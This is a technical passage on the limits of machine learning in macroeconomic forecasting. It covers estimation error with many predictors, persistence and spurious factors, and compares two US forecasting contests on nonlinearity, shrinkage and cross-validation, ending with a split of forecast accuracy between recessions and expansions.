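With twenty years of monthly data, having to estimate the coefficients raises the expected squared forecast error by about 2% for five factors and by 119% for 130 raw predictors. Getting the increase for the 130 predictors down to 5% would take 2,731 months of data, or almost 228 years.

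The year-ahead forecasts by De Mol and colleagues offer a test of the formula, because they kept adding principal components while the sample stayed at about 108 usable months. This table sets the mean squared error with ten components to 1 and compares the later rise with the one that the formula implies:

| Components | Formula | Industrial production | Consumer price inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
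| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 50 | 1.70 | 1.72 | 1.70 |
| 75 | 3.03 | 2.89 | 2.45 |

The match is closer than the assumptions justify, because consecutive year-ahead errors are correlated and the later components may carry some signal. Still, overfitting alone could explain most of the deterioration.

Chi and colleagues gave 130 monthly predictors to a linear model and a neural network, each with penalties of varying strength, and scored their forecasts of the next month's change in US unemployment from 2000 onwards. Without a penalty, the average absolute error of the median forecasts was 13% larger for the linear model and 50% larger for the neural network than for a benchmark that ignored every predictor. With a strong penalty, their errors were 7% and 6% smaller than the benchmark's, though gains this small could be luck. So a forecaster with a short sample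 can still use many predictors, but has to give up most of the freedom they offer.

Flexible methods don't have a fixed $k$ to put into the formula, but researchers can plot a learning curve, which shows how accuracy changes as the training sample grows. *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2019) used one to re-examine a 2018 finding by Makridakis and colleagues that traditional statistical methods beat machine learning on 1,045 monthly series. The longest of those series had only 144 observations.

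Cerqueira and colleagues took 90 longer series from several fields, including economics, healthcare and physics, and cut each to 1,000 observations. They trained ten methods on the first 18 observations, forecast the next one, added it to the training data and repeated this to the end of the series. Five were traditional statistical methods, such as exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average of past values that gives older values less weight. The other five, including a random forest, used the last ten values of the series as predictors.

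With up to about 144 observations, the statistical methods had the better average rank. With larger samples, machine learning ranked better in forecasts one step ahead. The difference was modest, with the best machine-learning method averaging a rank of 5.11 out of ten over all sample sizes, compared with 5.26 for the best statistical one. At 18 steps ahead, machine learning caught up as the sample grew but never clearly outranked the statistical methods.

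The experiment shows that a ranking from short series need not hold for longer ones, but it does not establish 144 months as the point at which macroeconomists should switch. Every method used only past values of the series it was forecasting, and the machine-learning methods had just ten inputs, whereas a macroeconomic forecaster may have 130 series. The experiment included neither factor models nor neural networks. The machine-learning group also contained a penalised linear regression, so the curves compare two research traditions as much as two degrees of flexibility.

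### Noise and the price of a curve

A nonlinear method can only repay its estimation cost by capturing something that the straight-line model misses. From the straight-line model's point of view, a missed curve is part of the noise. Suppose that capturing it removes a share $\delta$ of the noise variance and that the flexible model needs $p$ parameters to do so. Its expected squared error is then roughly

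$$(1-\delta)\,\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{T-p-1}\right)$$

Setting this equal to the error of a regression on $k$ factors and solving for $p$ gives the break-even point:

$$p = k + \delta\,(T-k-1)$$

Take five factors and a curve that removes 5% of the noise variance. At $T=240$ the break-even point is $5 + 0.05 \times 234 = 16.7$, so the flexible model can afford at most 16 parameters. At $T=80$, which is twenty years of quarterly data, it can afford 8. Other combinations follow from the same formula:

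| Noise variance removed | $T=80$ | $T=240$ | $T=671$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| 5% | 8 | 16 | 38 |
| 10% | 12 | 28 | 71 |
| 20% | 19 | 51 | 138 |

In the top row, where the gain from the curve is only 1%, 80 observations are too few to justify adding even one parameter to the original five.

Noise matters because it changes $\delta$, the curve's share of the variance that the factor regression leaves unexplained. Suppose the curve accounts for 2% of the target's total variance. If the regression leaves 40% of the total unexplained, $\delta$ is 5% and the allowance at $T=240$ is 16 parameters. If it leaves 90% unexplained, $\delta$ is 2.2% and the allowance falls to 10. The same curve is harder to find in the noisier series, and finding it improves the forecast proportionally less.

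The $p$ in these formulas is the number of effective parameters, which can be far below the number of weights in the model. It is calculated by raising one month's outcome by one unit, refitting the model, measuring how far that month's fitted value moves, and summing these movements over all months. For an ordinary regression with $k$ coefficients, the total is exactly $k$. For ridge, it is the sum of the weights $w_i$ on the components from the previous section. In the invented example there, the five ridge weights add up to about 2.6 effective parameters, compared with five for an ordinary regression. A neural network with 1,057 weights and a strong penalty might likewise have only a dozen or so. A regression tree with groups fixed in advance has one effective parameter per group, but a tree that searches 130 predictors for its splits has more, because the search also adapts to the noise.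 The break-even rule is only a guide for penalised models, since shrinking the coefficients reduces variance but adds some bias.

The experiment by Chi and colleagues also shows how the model complexity that the data can support depends on the signal. They used the same data to forecast the median and several other percentiles of next month's change in unemployment. The 95th percentile, for instance, is the value that the change should exceed only 5% of the time. They measured complexity by how much a model's fitted forecasts varied within the initial training sample, relative to those of an unpenalised model. A score of 0 means a constant forecast, and 1 means no penalty.

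The 95th percentile was fairly predictable. From 2000 onwards, the neural network cut the average loss by 29% at a complexity of 0.2, and it still beat the constant forecast at 0.6. For the 10th percentile, which concerns large falls in unemployment, the best setting cut the loss by 0.4%, and every complexity from 0.2 upwards did worse than the constant forecast. More complexity was therefore worthwhile when there was more signal. But a purely linear version cut the loss for the 95th percentile by 30%, so the extra complexity helped by using more of the predictors, not by capturing nonlinear relationships.

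### Persistence and the no-change forecast

If shocks to a series last a long time, its latest value is already a good forecast. Take an AR with one lag, written in deviations from the series' mean:

$$y_{t+1} = \rho\, y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The best possible one-step forecast is $\rho y_t$, and its squared error is $\sigma^2$, the variance of the new shock. The no-change forecast is $y_t$, so its error also includes $(1-\rho)y_t$. The variance of $y_t$ is $\sigma^2/(1-\rho^2)$, which makes the expected squared error of the no-change forecast $2\sigma^2/(1+\rho)$. At $\rho=0.95$ that is only 2.6% above the best possible. For $h$ steps ahead, the ratio of the two squared errors is $2/(1+\rho^h)$:

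| Coefficient $\rho$ | Excess error, 1 month ahead | Excess error, 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 5.3% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 6% |

A forecaster who uses only the history of a series with $\rho=0.95$ can therefore beat the no-change forecast only slightly one month ahead, whatever the method. Estimating a constant and a slope from 80 observations adds roughly 2/80, or 2.5%, to the squared error, which cancels almost all of this advantage. Any larger gain has to come from other series that help to predict the next shock. A year ahead, the possible gain is larger because the series has time to return towards its mean.

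The no-change forecast is hard to beat only when the target is persistent. Growth rates often have much lower coefficients than levels, and at $\rho=0.3$ the no-change forecast's squared error one month ahead is 54% above the lowest possible. A model may beat it there merely by forecasting the average.

Persistence also makes forecasting harder for tree methods. The best forecast of this series is a straight line in its last value, which a tree can only approximate with steps. With Gaussian shocks, $\rho=0.95$ and 16 groups with the best possible boundaries, the steps put a single tree's squared error about 9% above the minimum, even without estimation error. Averaging many trees smooths the steps, and some models discussed later add a linear part to the trees instead.

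### How many observations there really are

In a persistent series, this month's value mostly repeats last month's, so each new month adds little information. If a forecaster estimates the mean of such a series, its $T$ months are worth about

$$T_{\text{eff}} = T\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent observations. With $\rho=0.9$, 240 months are worth about 13. With $\rho=0.95$ they are worth 6.

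Persistence in a predictor does this damage to its estimated coefficient only if the forecast errors are persistent too. One-month-ahead errors usually aren't, at least for a good model, so a persistent predictor can still have a well-estimated coefficient. But in direct year-ahead forecasts, consecutive errors are correlated because they overlap. Suppose that the target adds up twelve months of unpredictable shocks and that each factor has an autoregressive coefficient of 0.9. The errors of neighbouring months then have a correlation of 11/12, those two months apart 10/12, and so on. As a result, 240 months carry about as much information on the coefficients as 29 independent observations. Estimating the coefficients on five factors now adds about 17% to the forecast error variance instead of 2%, and a curve that removes 5% of the noise variance can have only about 6 parameters, instead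 of 16, before estimation error cancels the gain. This may partly explain why small models hold up well at long horizons.

### Factors that aren't there

Persistent shocks can also make a factor model appear to find common factors where none exist. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) studies principal components of data with no common factors but with shocks that never fade. The simplest example is a large set of unrelated random walks, each of which adds an independent shock to its last value every month. The first component of 100 such series accounts for about 61% of their variance, compared with the little more than 1% one might expect from unrelated series. The share of component $k$ is close to $6/(k^2\pi^2)$, which gives 15% for the second component and 7% for the third.

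This happens because wandering paths resemble one another over a limited period. Most end up some distance from where they started, some higher and some lower. A smooth half-wave that falls over the sample fits much of that drift in every series, with a positive loading for some and a negative one for others. The next components are waves with more turns. These "factors" reflect how each series relates to its own past, not any connection between the series.

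These waves are a poor basis for forecasting. A slow half-wave may fit a persistent target well in the sample, but its shape depends on where the sample begins and ends. Adding ten years of data stretches the wave and changes the supposed factor's value in every past month. Flexible methods have a related problem, since a tree that splits on the level of a drifting series may in effect be splitting the sample by date.

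Few economists would apply principal components to pure random walks, but milder persistence has a similar effect. Onatski and Wang (2024), in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots*, extended the theory to series whose shocks fade slowly and at different rates. In one of their cases, which for 240 months means autoregressive coefficients spread between 0.96 and 1, the first component of unrelated series accounts for 38% of the variance. They also describe a 2009 warning from Harald Uhlig, who examined 245 quarterly macroeconomic series from 1980 to 2007. When he generated unrelated artificial series with similar persistence, their components accounted for almost the same share of the variance as those of the real data, and he at first suspected a coding error.

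When the data are persistent, a high share of variance is weak evidence for a factor, because related and unrelated series can produce the same shares. This doesn't prove that the real factors were spurious.

The obvious remedy is to difference the data, replacing each value with its change since the previous month. For a random walk the change is just the new shock, so unrelated series no longer have anything that looks common. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020), in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, simulated 50 unrelated series with 100 observations each and measured the share of the first component:

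| Coefficient of each series | Share in levels | Share in differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| 0.68 | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| 0.90 | 22.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.97 | 37.0% | 5.6% |

Differencing removed the illusion at every level of persistence and did little harm where there was none. Gonzalo and Pitarakis therefore suggest differencing persistent series before extracting components, even if their shocks eventually fade.

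Their simulations contained no real factors, however, so they could not show the harm differencing can do. Differencing protects against false factors by weakening slow-moving factors, including real ones. Suppose every series is the sum of a common factor with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.95 and independent noise, each with variance 1. In levels, the factor accounts for half of each series' variance. The month-to-month change in the factor has a variance of only 0.1, while the change in the noise has a variance of 2, so in differences the factor's share drops to 5%. In an average of 100 such series, differencing lowers the ratio of signal to noise from 100 to 5.

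Standard practice is to difference some series and not others, depending on whether they seem to return to a mean. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, point out that a series with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.99 looks almost exactly like a random walk. Yet the usual rule keeps the first in levels and differences the second, which makes them look nothing alike. More data solves the problem only slowly. When half of 100 unrelated series had a coefficient of 0.99 and the rest were pure noise, a standard criterion still selected at least one factor in every simulated sample of 1,000 observations.

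They propose treating every series the same way. For monthly data, the researcher regresses each series on a constant and twelve of its own values from at least two years earlier, then extracts components from the forecast errors. The regression adapts to the persistence of each series, so the researcher doesn't have to decide which to difference.

The choice of horizon involves the same trade-off. Two-year forecast errors keep slow cyclical movements, but are themselves persistent. In simulations with 50 unrelated random walks and 50 series of pure noise, they correctly indicated zero factors in only 3% of samples with 400 months, but in 79% with 600 months and in all samples with 800. One-month errors gave the right answer in every sample, even with 100 months, but they are more vulnerable to extreme months like those of 2020. In an example with occasional large shocks, 1.4% of one-month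 errors lie more than four standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.005% of two-year errors.

Factors found in persistent series can be real. When half of the series shared a common trend, Hamilton and colleagues recovered exactly one factor in every sample, from both the raw levels and the two-year errors. Onatski and Wang advise always comparing results in levels with results in differences. A factor that appears only in levels may be a real slow movement or an artefact, and the forecaster needs other evidence to tell which.

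### When crises are few

Short samples, noise and persistence reinforce one another most when a nonlinear relationship matters only in crises. In the United States, only 12% of the months from 1980 to 2017 were recession months. If errors were equally large in good times and bad, a model that helped only in recessions would have to remove 40% of the noise variance in those months to remove 5% overall. Recession errors are usually larger, so the required reduction is smaller. If they are twice as large, recessions account for 36% of all squared error, and the model needs to remove only 14% of the noise variance in those months.

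The model still has to learn the curve from 56 months in five recessions. Suppose each recession lasts eleven months and conditions within it have a monthly autoregressive coefficient of 0.9. The five episodes then provide about as much information about the average outcome in a recession as seven independent observations would. That might be enough to estimate one extra coefficient, such as a steeper response to the first factor when it is very low, but not to estimate in detail how 130 indicators interact in a recession.

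Estimation errors also harm forecasts most in a crisis. The squared error they add in a given month is roughly proportional to the squared distance of the predictors from their averages. With 240 observations and five factors, each one standard deviation from its mean, they add about 2%. If all five are three standard deviations away, they add 19%. For a flexible model with 16 effective parameters and predictors equally far from their averages, they add 60%. The curve would then have to remove about a quarter of the noise variance in that month for the flexible model to match the five-factor model. A forecaster can reduce the added error by allowing only one or two simple curves, or by using data from other countries or other series, as the pretrained models discussed later do.

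## Long forecasting contests that test one feature at a time

When a random forest with 130 predictors beats an autoregression, the cause could be the extra data, the nonlinearity, or the way the forecaster chose the settings. Two long contests on US data separate these causes by changing one ingredient at a time, but their results seem to conflict. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022), who scored forecasts for 1980 to 2017, called nonlinearity "the true game changer". Chi and colleagues (October 2025) found that a neural network and its linear version gave almost the same forecasts. Much of the disagreement disappears when both studies are compared at a one-month horizon, but some remains at one year.

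### Forecast errors as treatment effects

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues describe their experiment as a medical trial, with four features of machine learning as the "treatments" and two ordinary models, the AR and the factor-augmented regression, as the "patients". The four features are nonlinear functions, other ways of shrinking a large set of predictors, cross-validation, and a different loss function in training. The combinations make 46 models, of which 14 use only the target's own past and 32 also use FRED-MD. Each model forecasts five targets 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months ahead: industrial production, the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation, housing starts and the term spread (the ten-year Treasury rate minus the federal funds rate). For every target except the spread, the models forecast the average growth or change over the whole horizon, so the quantity being forecast at two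 years is fairly smooth.

The next step is to put all the forecast errors on one scale. For the forecast of variable $v$ that model $m$ makes at date $t$ for $h$ months ahead, with error $e$, the score is

$$R^2_{t,h,v,m} = 1 - \frac{e^2_{t,h,v,m}}{\text{variance of the target}}$$

They call this a pseudo-$R^2$. They then take a set of models that differ only in the feature under study and run the regression

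$$R^2_{t,h,v,m} = \alpha D_m + \phi_{t,v,h} + u_{t,h,v,m}$$

where $D_m$ is 1 for models with the feature and 0 for models without it. The term $\phi_{t,v,h}$ is a separate constant for every combination of date, variable and horizon. It absorbs how hard that particular outcome was to forecast for all the models, which leaves $\alpha$ as the average gain from the feature. With one target and only two models, testing whether $\alpha$ is zero amounts to a Diebold–Mariano test.

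Suppose the target's variance is 4. In a quiet month, the linear model's error is 1.0 and the nonlinear model's is 1.1. Their scores are 0.75 and 0.70, so nonlinearity lowers the score by 0.05. In a crisis month, their errors are 6 and 5 and their scores are −8 and −5.25, so nonlinearity raises the score by 2.75. The average effect over the two months is a gain of 1.35, which comes from the crisis month. The regression isolates the effect of nonlinearity, but a few bad months still weigh heavily in its estimate because the scores use squared errors.

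$\alpha$ is measured in points of the target's variance, so an effect of 23% does not mean that errors are 23% smaller. If the linear model's mean squared error is 90% of the variance, an effect of that size lowers it to 67%, and the nonlinear model's RMSE is then 0.86 times the linear model's.

### What nonlinearity added

That figure of 23% is the largest effect of nonlinearity that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report. For industrial production and the term spread, the gains were statistically significant at all five horizons, and for the other three targets they were significant in most cases. They generally grew with the horizon. The forecasts of unemployment show the pattern clearly. These are RMSEs relative to an AR, with all the settings chosen by five-fold cross-validation:

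| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor-augmented regression | 0.935 | 0.895 | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.915 |
| Kernel ridge regression on factors | 0.938 | 0.907 | 0.827 | 0.817 | 0.795 |
| Random forest on factors | 0.932 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.854 | 0.785 |
| Kernel ridge regression on the target's past | 0.940 | 0.910 | 0.878 | 0.869 | 0.852 |

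Allowing for nonlinear relationships does not improve forecasts one or three months ahead. At one year, the kernel method's error is 12% smaller than that of the linear regression on factors, and at two years the random forest's error is 14% smaller.

When the models included factors, kernel ridge regression and random forests gave statistically similar gains for every target except inflation. This suggests that the benefit came from nonlinearity in general and not from a particular algorithm. Without factors, kernel ridge regression still improved the forecasts for all five targets, while random forests improved only those for industrial production and inflation and made the others worse. The gains without factors are also less secure because, unlike the gains with factors, they disappeared when the researchers scored the forecasts by absolute error instead of squared error.

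Flexibility can also make short-horizon forecasts much less accurate. For the term spread one month ahead, the error from kernel ridge regression on factors was 38% larger than the AR's, while the error from a factor-augmented regression was 5% smaller than the AR's.

An appendix repeats the exercise with boosted trees and neural networks. The networks had either one layer of 32 units or two layers of 32 and 16, and each forecast was the average of five networks. The gains were again larger at 9, 12 and 24 months. But this time the gains were largest for inflation and housing starts, and those for real activity were smaller than with the kernel method and random forests.

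Quarterly data gave weaker results for GDP, the target that many forecasters care about most. Using FRED-QD up to 2018, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found significant gains from nonlinearity for investment, disposable income and consumer prices, but none for GDP or consumption. Two quarters ahead, a factor-augmented regression had a relative RMSE of 0.81 for GDP, compared with 0.91 for a random forest on factors. The forest was clearly ahead only at eight quarters, at 0.86 against 1.00. Quarterly samples have a third as many observations as monthly ones, which would make nonlinear relationships harder to estimate, but the different targets may also explain the weaker results.

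### Other ways to shrink the predictors

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested alternatives to keeping just a few principal components. They applied ridge, lasso and the elastic net to three sets of inputs: the raw series, all the components of those series, and all the components of the series and their lags together. They chose the penalty in two ways for each combination, which made 18 models.

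On average none of them improved on the factor-augmented regression, and a sparse model could lower pseudo-$R^2$ by as much as 20 points. One exception was industrial production three months ahead, where lasso on the components of the series and their lags had the lowest error of all 46 models, with a relative RMSE of 0.913, compared with 0.977 for the factor-augmented regression. But a forecaster would have needed to know in advance which penalty to pair with which inputs, and no pairing was reliably better across targets. Ridge and factor models are nearly equivalent, which is one reason to expect similar accuracy.

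An earlier contest, Kim and Swanson's *Mining big data using parsimonious factor, machine learning, variable selection and shrinkage* (2018), compared several ways of extracting components, along with boosting, model averaging, ridge and the elastic net, on targets that included unemployment, inflation and GDP. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues say their own results on shrinkage agree with that study, though they note that Smeekes and Wijler (2018) reached the opposite conclusion.

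### Recessions, expansions and uncertainty

The evidence on stable and turbulent periods looks inconsistent at first. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that the gains from nonlinearity rise with macroeconomic uncertainty, financial stress and falling house prices, conditions typical of a crisis. Yet when they split the months by NBER dates, nonlinearity helped more in expansions than in recessions. Linear factor-augmented regressions were the most accurate of all the models for industrial production in recessions at 1, 3 and 9 months ahead, with errors 21%, 30% and 23% smaller than the AR model's.

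The published tables give scores for the whole period and for recessions, but not for expansions. It is possible to work out the missing scores, because 56 of the 456 months were recession months and the two groups' squared errors must add up to the total. The table does this for industrial production. Both models use factors, both use five-fold cross-validation, and the figures are RMSEs relative to the AR in the same phase:

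| Horizon | Linear, recessions | Kernel, recessions | Linear, expansions | Kernel, expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.79 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 3 months | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| 9 months | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| 12 months | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| 24 months | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

The linear regression on factors did well in recessions at every horizon, but from three to twelve months ahead it did worse than a plain AR in expansions. At nine months its error in expansions was 20% larger than the AR's. The kernel method did about as well in recessions at nine and twelve months, and avoided most of the loss in expansions. At nine months, it reduced squared error relative to the linear regression by about 1.7 times as much in the average expansion month as in the average recession month. At twelve months, the ratio was about 1.2. For this target, at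 these horizons, nonlinear methods mostly prevented the linear factor model's losses in expansions, so their larger effect there isn't evidence that they found a new signal.

A possible reason is that a straight line has the same slope in all conditions. If production responds strongly to the factors only in a slump, the estimated slope is too steep for ordinary months, and the linear forecast moves too much when the factors change slightly. A kernel method can fit a flatter curve in those months. But few earlier months resemble a deep slump, so its forecast then drifts back towards a constant. That would be consistent with its poor results in recessions when forecasting one and three months ahead.

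Unemployment shows a similar split by horizon. In recessions, linear regressions on factors were the most accurate at 1 and 3 months (with a ridge penalty at 3 months), and random forests on factors were the most accurate at 9, 12 and 24 months.

The link with uncertainty comes from a separate regression that lets the effect of nonlinearity vary with economic conditions. Its main version uses only the horizons of 9, 12 and 24 months. For models with factors, a one-standard-deviation increase in the uncertainty index raised the gain from nonlinearity by 35 points of pseudo-$R^2$. Tighter financial conditions, falling house prices and lower interest rates also raised it. In the last twenty years of the test, financial conditions mattered more, at 20 points, and uncertainty less, at about 10.

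This regression uses conditions on the date a forecast is made, whereas the recession split uses the month being forecast. For example, a forecast for December 2009 made in December 2008 was made when uncertainty was very high, but it counts towards the expansions because the recession ended in June 2009. Nonlinear methods could therefore gain most on forecasts made in a crisis and still show larger gains in expansions, if they were better at predicting the recovery. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues don't test this directly, but it would make their two findings compatible.

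Part of the link with uncertainty may also be arithmetic. Suppose a nonlinear method always cuts the squared error by 10%. The gain is then 5 points when the squared error is half the target's variance and 20 points when it is twice the variance, although the relative improvement is the same. Since errors tend to be large when uncertainty is high, we should expect some rise in the measured gain even if nonlinearity is equally useful at all times.

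Goulet Coulombe and colleagues repeated the monthly exercise with 139 Canadian series and forecasts for 2000 to 2017, which provides a partial check. The gains from nonlinearity were smaller. They remained important for inflation and housing but were not significant on average for real activity. The researchers attribute this to Canada's tightly regulated banks and the absence of a housing bust, which would support the idea that nonlinearity captures financial trouble. But the Canadian data start in 1981, so the first forecasts rested on only 19 years of history, and the short sample alone could have reduced the gains.

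### How the choice of settings affects the result

Since most nonlinear methods rely on cross-validation, some of their apparent advantage could come from cross-validation rather than nonlinearity. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues checked this with linear models, whose settings can be chosen by cross-validation or by a formula. They compared cross-validation with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a formula that penalizes a model for each extra coefficient.

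Five-fold cross-validation did as well as the BIC, to within 0.04 points of pseudo-$R^2$. Validation on the most recent 25% of the data did slightly worse, by 1.4 points. Both differences are tiny compared with the effects of nonlinearity, so cross-validation can't explain those effects.

Across all the models that rely on validation, five-fold cross-validation was at least as good as validation on recent data for almost every target and horizon. Validation on recent data did badly mainly in recessions, when forecasting industrial production, unemployment and the term spread. If the most recent 25% of the sample was calm, this method picks settings that suit a calm economy. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that smaller models tend to do better in expansions and larger ones in recessions, so the chosen model may be too small when a downturn begins.

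This is an average, however. The factor-augmented regressions that forecast industrial production best in recessions at three and nine months used validation on recent data. In the quarterly exercise, both methods did worse than the BIC for linear regressions on factors, five-fold cross-validation by 8.3 points and validation on recent data by 6.7. Five-fold cross-validation did better than the BIC in recessions, but over the whole period a forecaster with quarterly data and a linear factor model would have done better with the BIC.

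The last feature that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested was the loss function. Support vector regression ignores errors below a threshold and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size rather than their square, so a few extreme months have less influence on the fit. Compared with otherwise identical models, it usually reduced accuracy, mostly because of large losses in recessions. A model apparently needs those extreme months to learn how recessions work. Where support vector regression did well, kernel ridge regression usually did slightly better, so the gains came from nonlinearity rather than the loss function.

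### Unemployment risk and the complexity index

Chi and colleagues asked a different question about the same economy. They wanted to forecast the risks to unemployment, and not just its most likely path, so they forecast seven percentiles of the change in the unemployment rate over the next month. For a percentile $\tau$, a forecast $q$ and an outcome $y$, they used the pinball loss:

$$L_\tau(y,q) = \tau\max(y-q,0) + (1-\tau)\max(q-y,0)$$

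At the 95th percentile, the loss is 0.095 when the outcome is 0.1 points above the forecast, but only 0.005 when it is 0.1 points below. The best forecast under this loss is therefore a high one. At the 50th percentile, the loss is half the absolute error in either direction.

Chi and colleagues tried models with zero, one or two hidden layers of two, four or eight units each, and a slope of 0, 0.5 or 1 (the linear case) for negative inputs. They chose among these designs and many strengths of the ridge penalty based on the forecasts for 1980 to 1999. For the test from 2000, they kept the settings fixed but re-estimated the weights as new data arrived.

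With so many possible settings, it is hard to tell which ones mattered. A large network with a strong penalty may behave much like a small one with a weak penalty. The complexity score described earlier, which they call the complexity index, reduces all this to one number:

$$r = \frac{\text{variance of the model's fitted forecasts}}{\text{variance of the fitted forecasts with no penalty}}$$

Both variances come from the data up to January 1980, and $r$ runs from 0 for a constant forecast to 1 for an unpenalised model. For each target value of $r$ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, they pick the combination of design and penalty that comes closest. This assumes that models with the same $r$ forecast about equally well, which they found to be a reasonable approximation when they checked it against the full set of designs.

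The best results came at an index of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Since the index is a ratio of variances, the standard deviation of these forecasts was between 32% and 55% of that of the unpenalised model's forecasts. The best range was similar in the validation and test periods, so a choice based on data from before 2000 still worked afterwards. For the lower percentiles the best range was 0 to 0.2, and for the upper ones, where the predictors held more information, it was 0.2 to 0.4. Without any penalty, the network's loss at the 5th percentile was 82% higher than that of a forecaster who ignored the predictors.

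The index measures how far the forecasts move but not whether the relationship is curved. This makes it useful for comparing a network with a linear model, because both can have the same complexity. The table shows the comparison at an index of 0.2 for the test period. The baseline is a forecast that uses no predictors, and negative changes are improvements:

| Percentile | Baseline loss | Change with the network | Change with the linear model |
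|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 80.7 | −4.5 | −4.4 |
| 10th | 63.7 | +1.7 | +0.2 |
| 25th | 54.4 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| 50th | 54.0 | −3.2 | −3.8 |
| 75th | 61.6 | −6.5 | −5.7 |
| 90th | 79.6 | −9.1 | −14.7 |
| 95th | 95.6 | −27.5 | −27.0 |

The two reductions from the baseline at the 95th percentile each have a standard error of about 12, so the evidence that the predictors help is reasonably good. Chi and colleagues do not report a standard error for the difference between the two models, but a difference of 0.5 on a baseline of 95.6 would hardly matter to a forecaster even if it were statistically significant.

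The linear model's apparent advantage at the 90th percentile depends on the chosen complexity. At an index of 0.3, the network's improvement there is 19.9 and the linear model's is 17.1. Neither model has a consistent advantage. When Chi and colleagues plotted the forecasts over time, the network's forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of its linear version.

### Why the two studies disagree

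The simplest explanation is the horizon. Chi and colleagues mainly forecast unemployment one month ahead, and at that horizon Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found no gain for unemployment either. Their relative RMSEs were 0.935 for the linear regression on factors, 0.938 for the kernel method and 0.932 for the random forest. The most accurate of their 46 models was also linear, an elastic net on all the principal components, at 0.907.

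The horizon doesn't explain everything. Chi and colleagues also forecast the change in unemployment one year ahead, and again the network and its linear version looked nearly identical. At that horizon, the kernel method's error had been 12% smaller than the linear method's. But Chi and colleagues show their one-year result only in a pair of charts, without reporting losses, and a difference of that size could be hard to see. If one forecast has an RMSE of 1.00 and another has one of 0.88, the typical gap between the two forecasts could be as small as 0.12, which few readers would notice on a chart covering more than forty years.

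The choice of target may explain some of the rest. Chi and colleagues tested unemployment and industrial production, but not inflation or housing starts, the targets for which neural networks had helped most in Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' study. In that study, neural networks improved forecasts of real activity less than the other nonlinear methods did.

The difference in loss functions seems less important. Chi and colleagues trained their models mainly on pinball loss and Goulet Coulombe and colleagues mostly on squared error, but the second group still found gains from nonlinear methods on factors when they scored forecasts by absolute error. The published version of their study, whose data accompany *How is machine learning useful for macroeconomic forecasting? (replication data)* (2022), adds that nonlinearity also helps density forecasts, which cover the whole range of outcomes,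 so focusing on risks instead of averages is not enough to remove the gains. The training loss does matter for stability. Chi and colleagues found that forecasts from a model trained on squared error became erratic after the outbreak of COVID-19, while those trained on pinball loss stayed plausible. The contest run by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues ended in 2017, before the pandemic.

The two studies also gave their nonlinear methods different inputs. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues estimated the factors first and then fitted a curve to them, whereas Chi and colleagues gave the network all 130 series and had it learn to summarise them and forecast at the same time. Fan and Gu's theory favours estimating the factors first, so the network may have had a harder task than the kernel method. This is a fairly good guess, but neither study tested it by running the other's version.

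The linear competitor may also have been too weak in the earlier contest. Chi and colleagues used a carefully penalised linear model, while the standard factor-augmented regression has no penalty on its coefficients. In the published scores for unemployment at twelve months, adding a ridge penalty to the factor-augmented regression left its relative RMSE at 0.93, and using ridge on all the principal components lowered it to 0.91. The kernel method scored 0.82, so better shrinkage would have closed only about a fifth of the gap.

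The remaining difference is how the studies chose their settings. Chi and colleagues chose once, using forecasts for 1980 to 1999, and included linear models among their candidates. If the selected slope was at or near 1, the "full" model was nearly linear by design, and its agreement with the linear version shows mainly that curves had not improved forecasts before 2000. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues chose again every two years, so their models could become more curved after the 2008 financial crisis if the data supported it. A researcher could test whether this matters by giving the network estimated factors, updating its settings regularly, and reporting its losses at one and two years alongside those of a linear model.

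## Recessions and expansions scored separately

In the contest run by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, linear regressions on factors beat the AR at forecasting industrial production in recessions but often lost to it in expansions. An average over the whole period conceals this kind of pattern. Here is an invented test of 134 quarters, with the average squared errors of an AR and a factor model:

| Phase | Quarters | AR | Factor model | Relative RMSE |
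|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansions | 120 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Recessions | 14 | 16.00 | 10.00 | 0.79 |
| Whole period | 134 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 0.88 |

A paper that reported only the last row would conclude that the factor model's RMSE was 12% lower. Yet the factor model was worse in expansions, which make up 90% of the quarters. If $R$ is the relative RMSE, then

$$R^2_{\text{all}} = w\,R^2_{\text{rec}} + (1-w)\,R^2_{\text{exp}}$$

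where $w$ is the share of the AR's total squared error that falls in recessions. Here $w$ is 224/344, or 65%, so the 14 recession quarters count for nearly twice as much as the other 120.

The average is still the right guide for a forecaster who must use the same model in every quarter and wants to minimize mean squared error. That forecaster should choose the factor model. But the average doesn't show that the AR is the better choice for a forecaster who is fairly sure the next quarter will be an ordinary one.

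### Early evidence from US output

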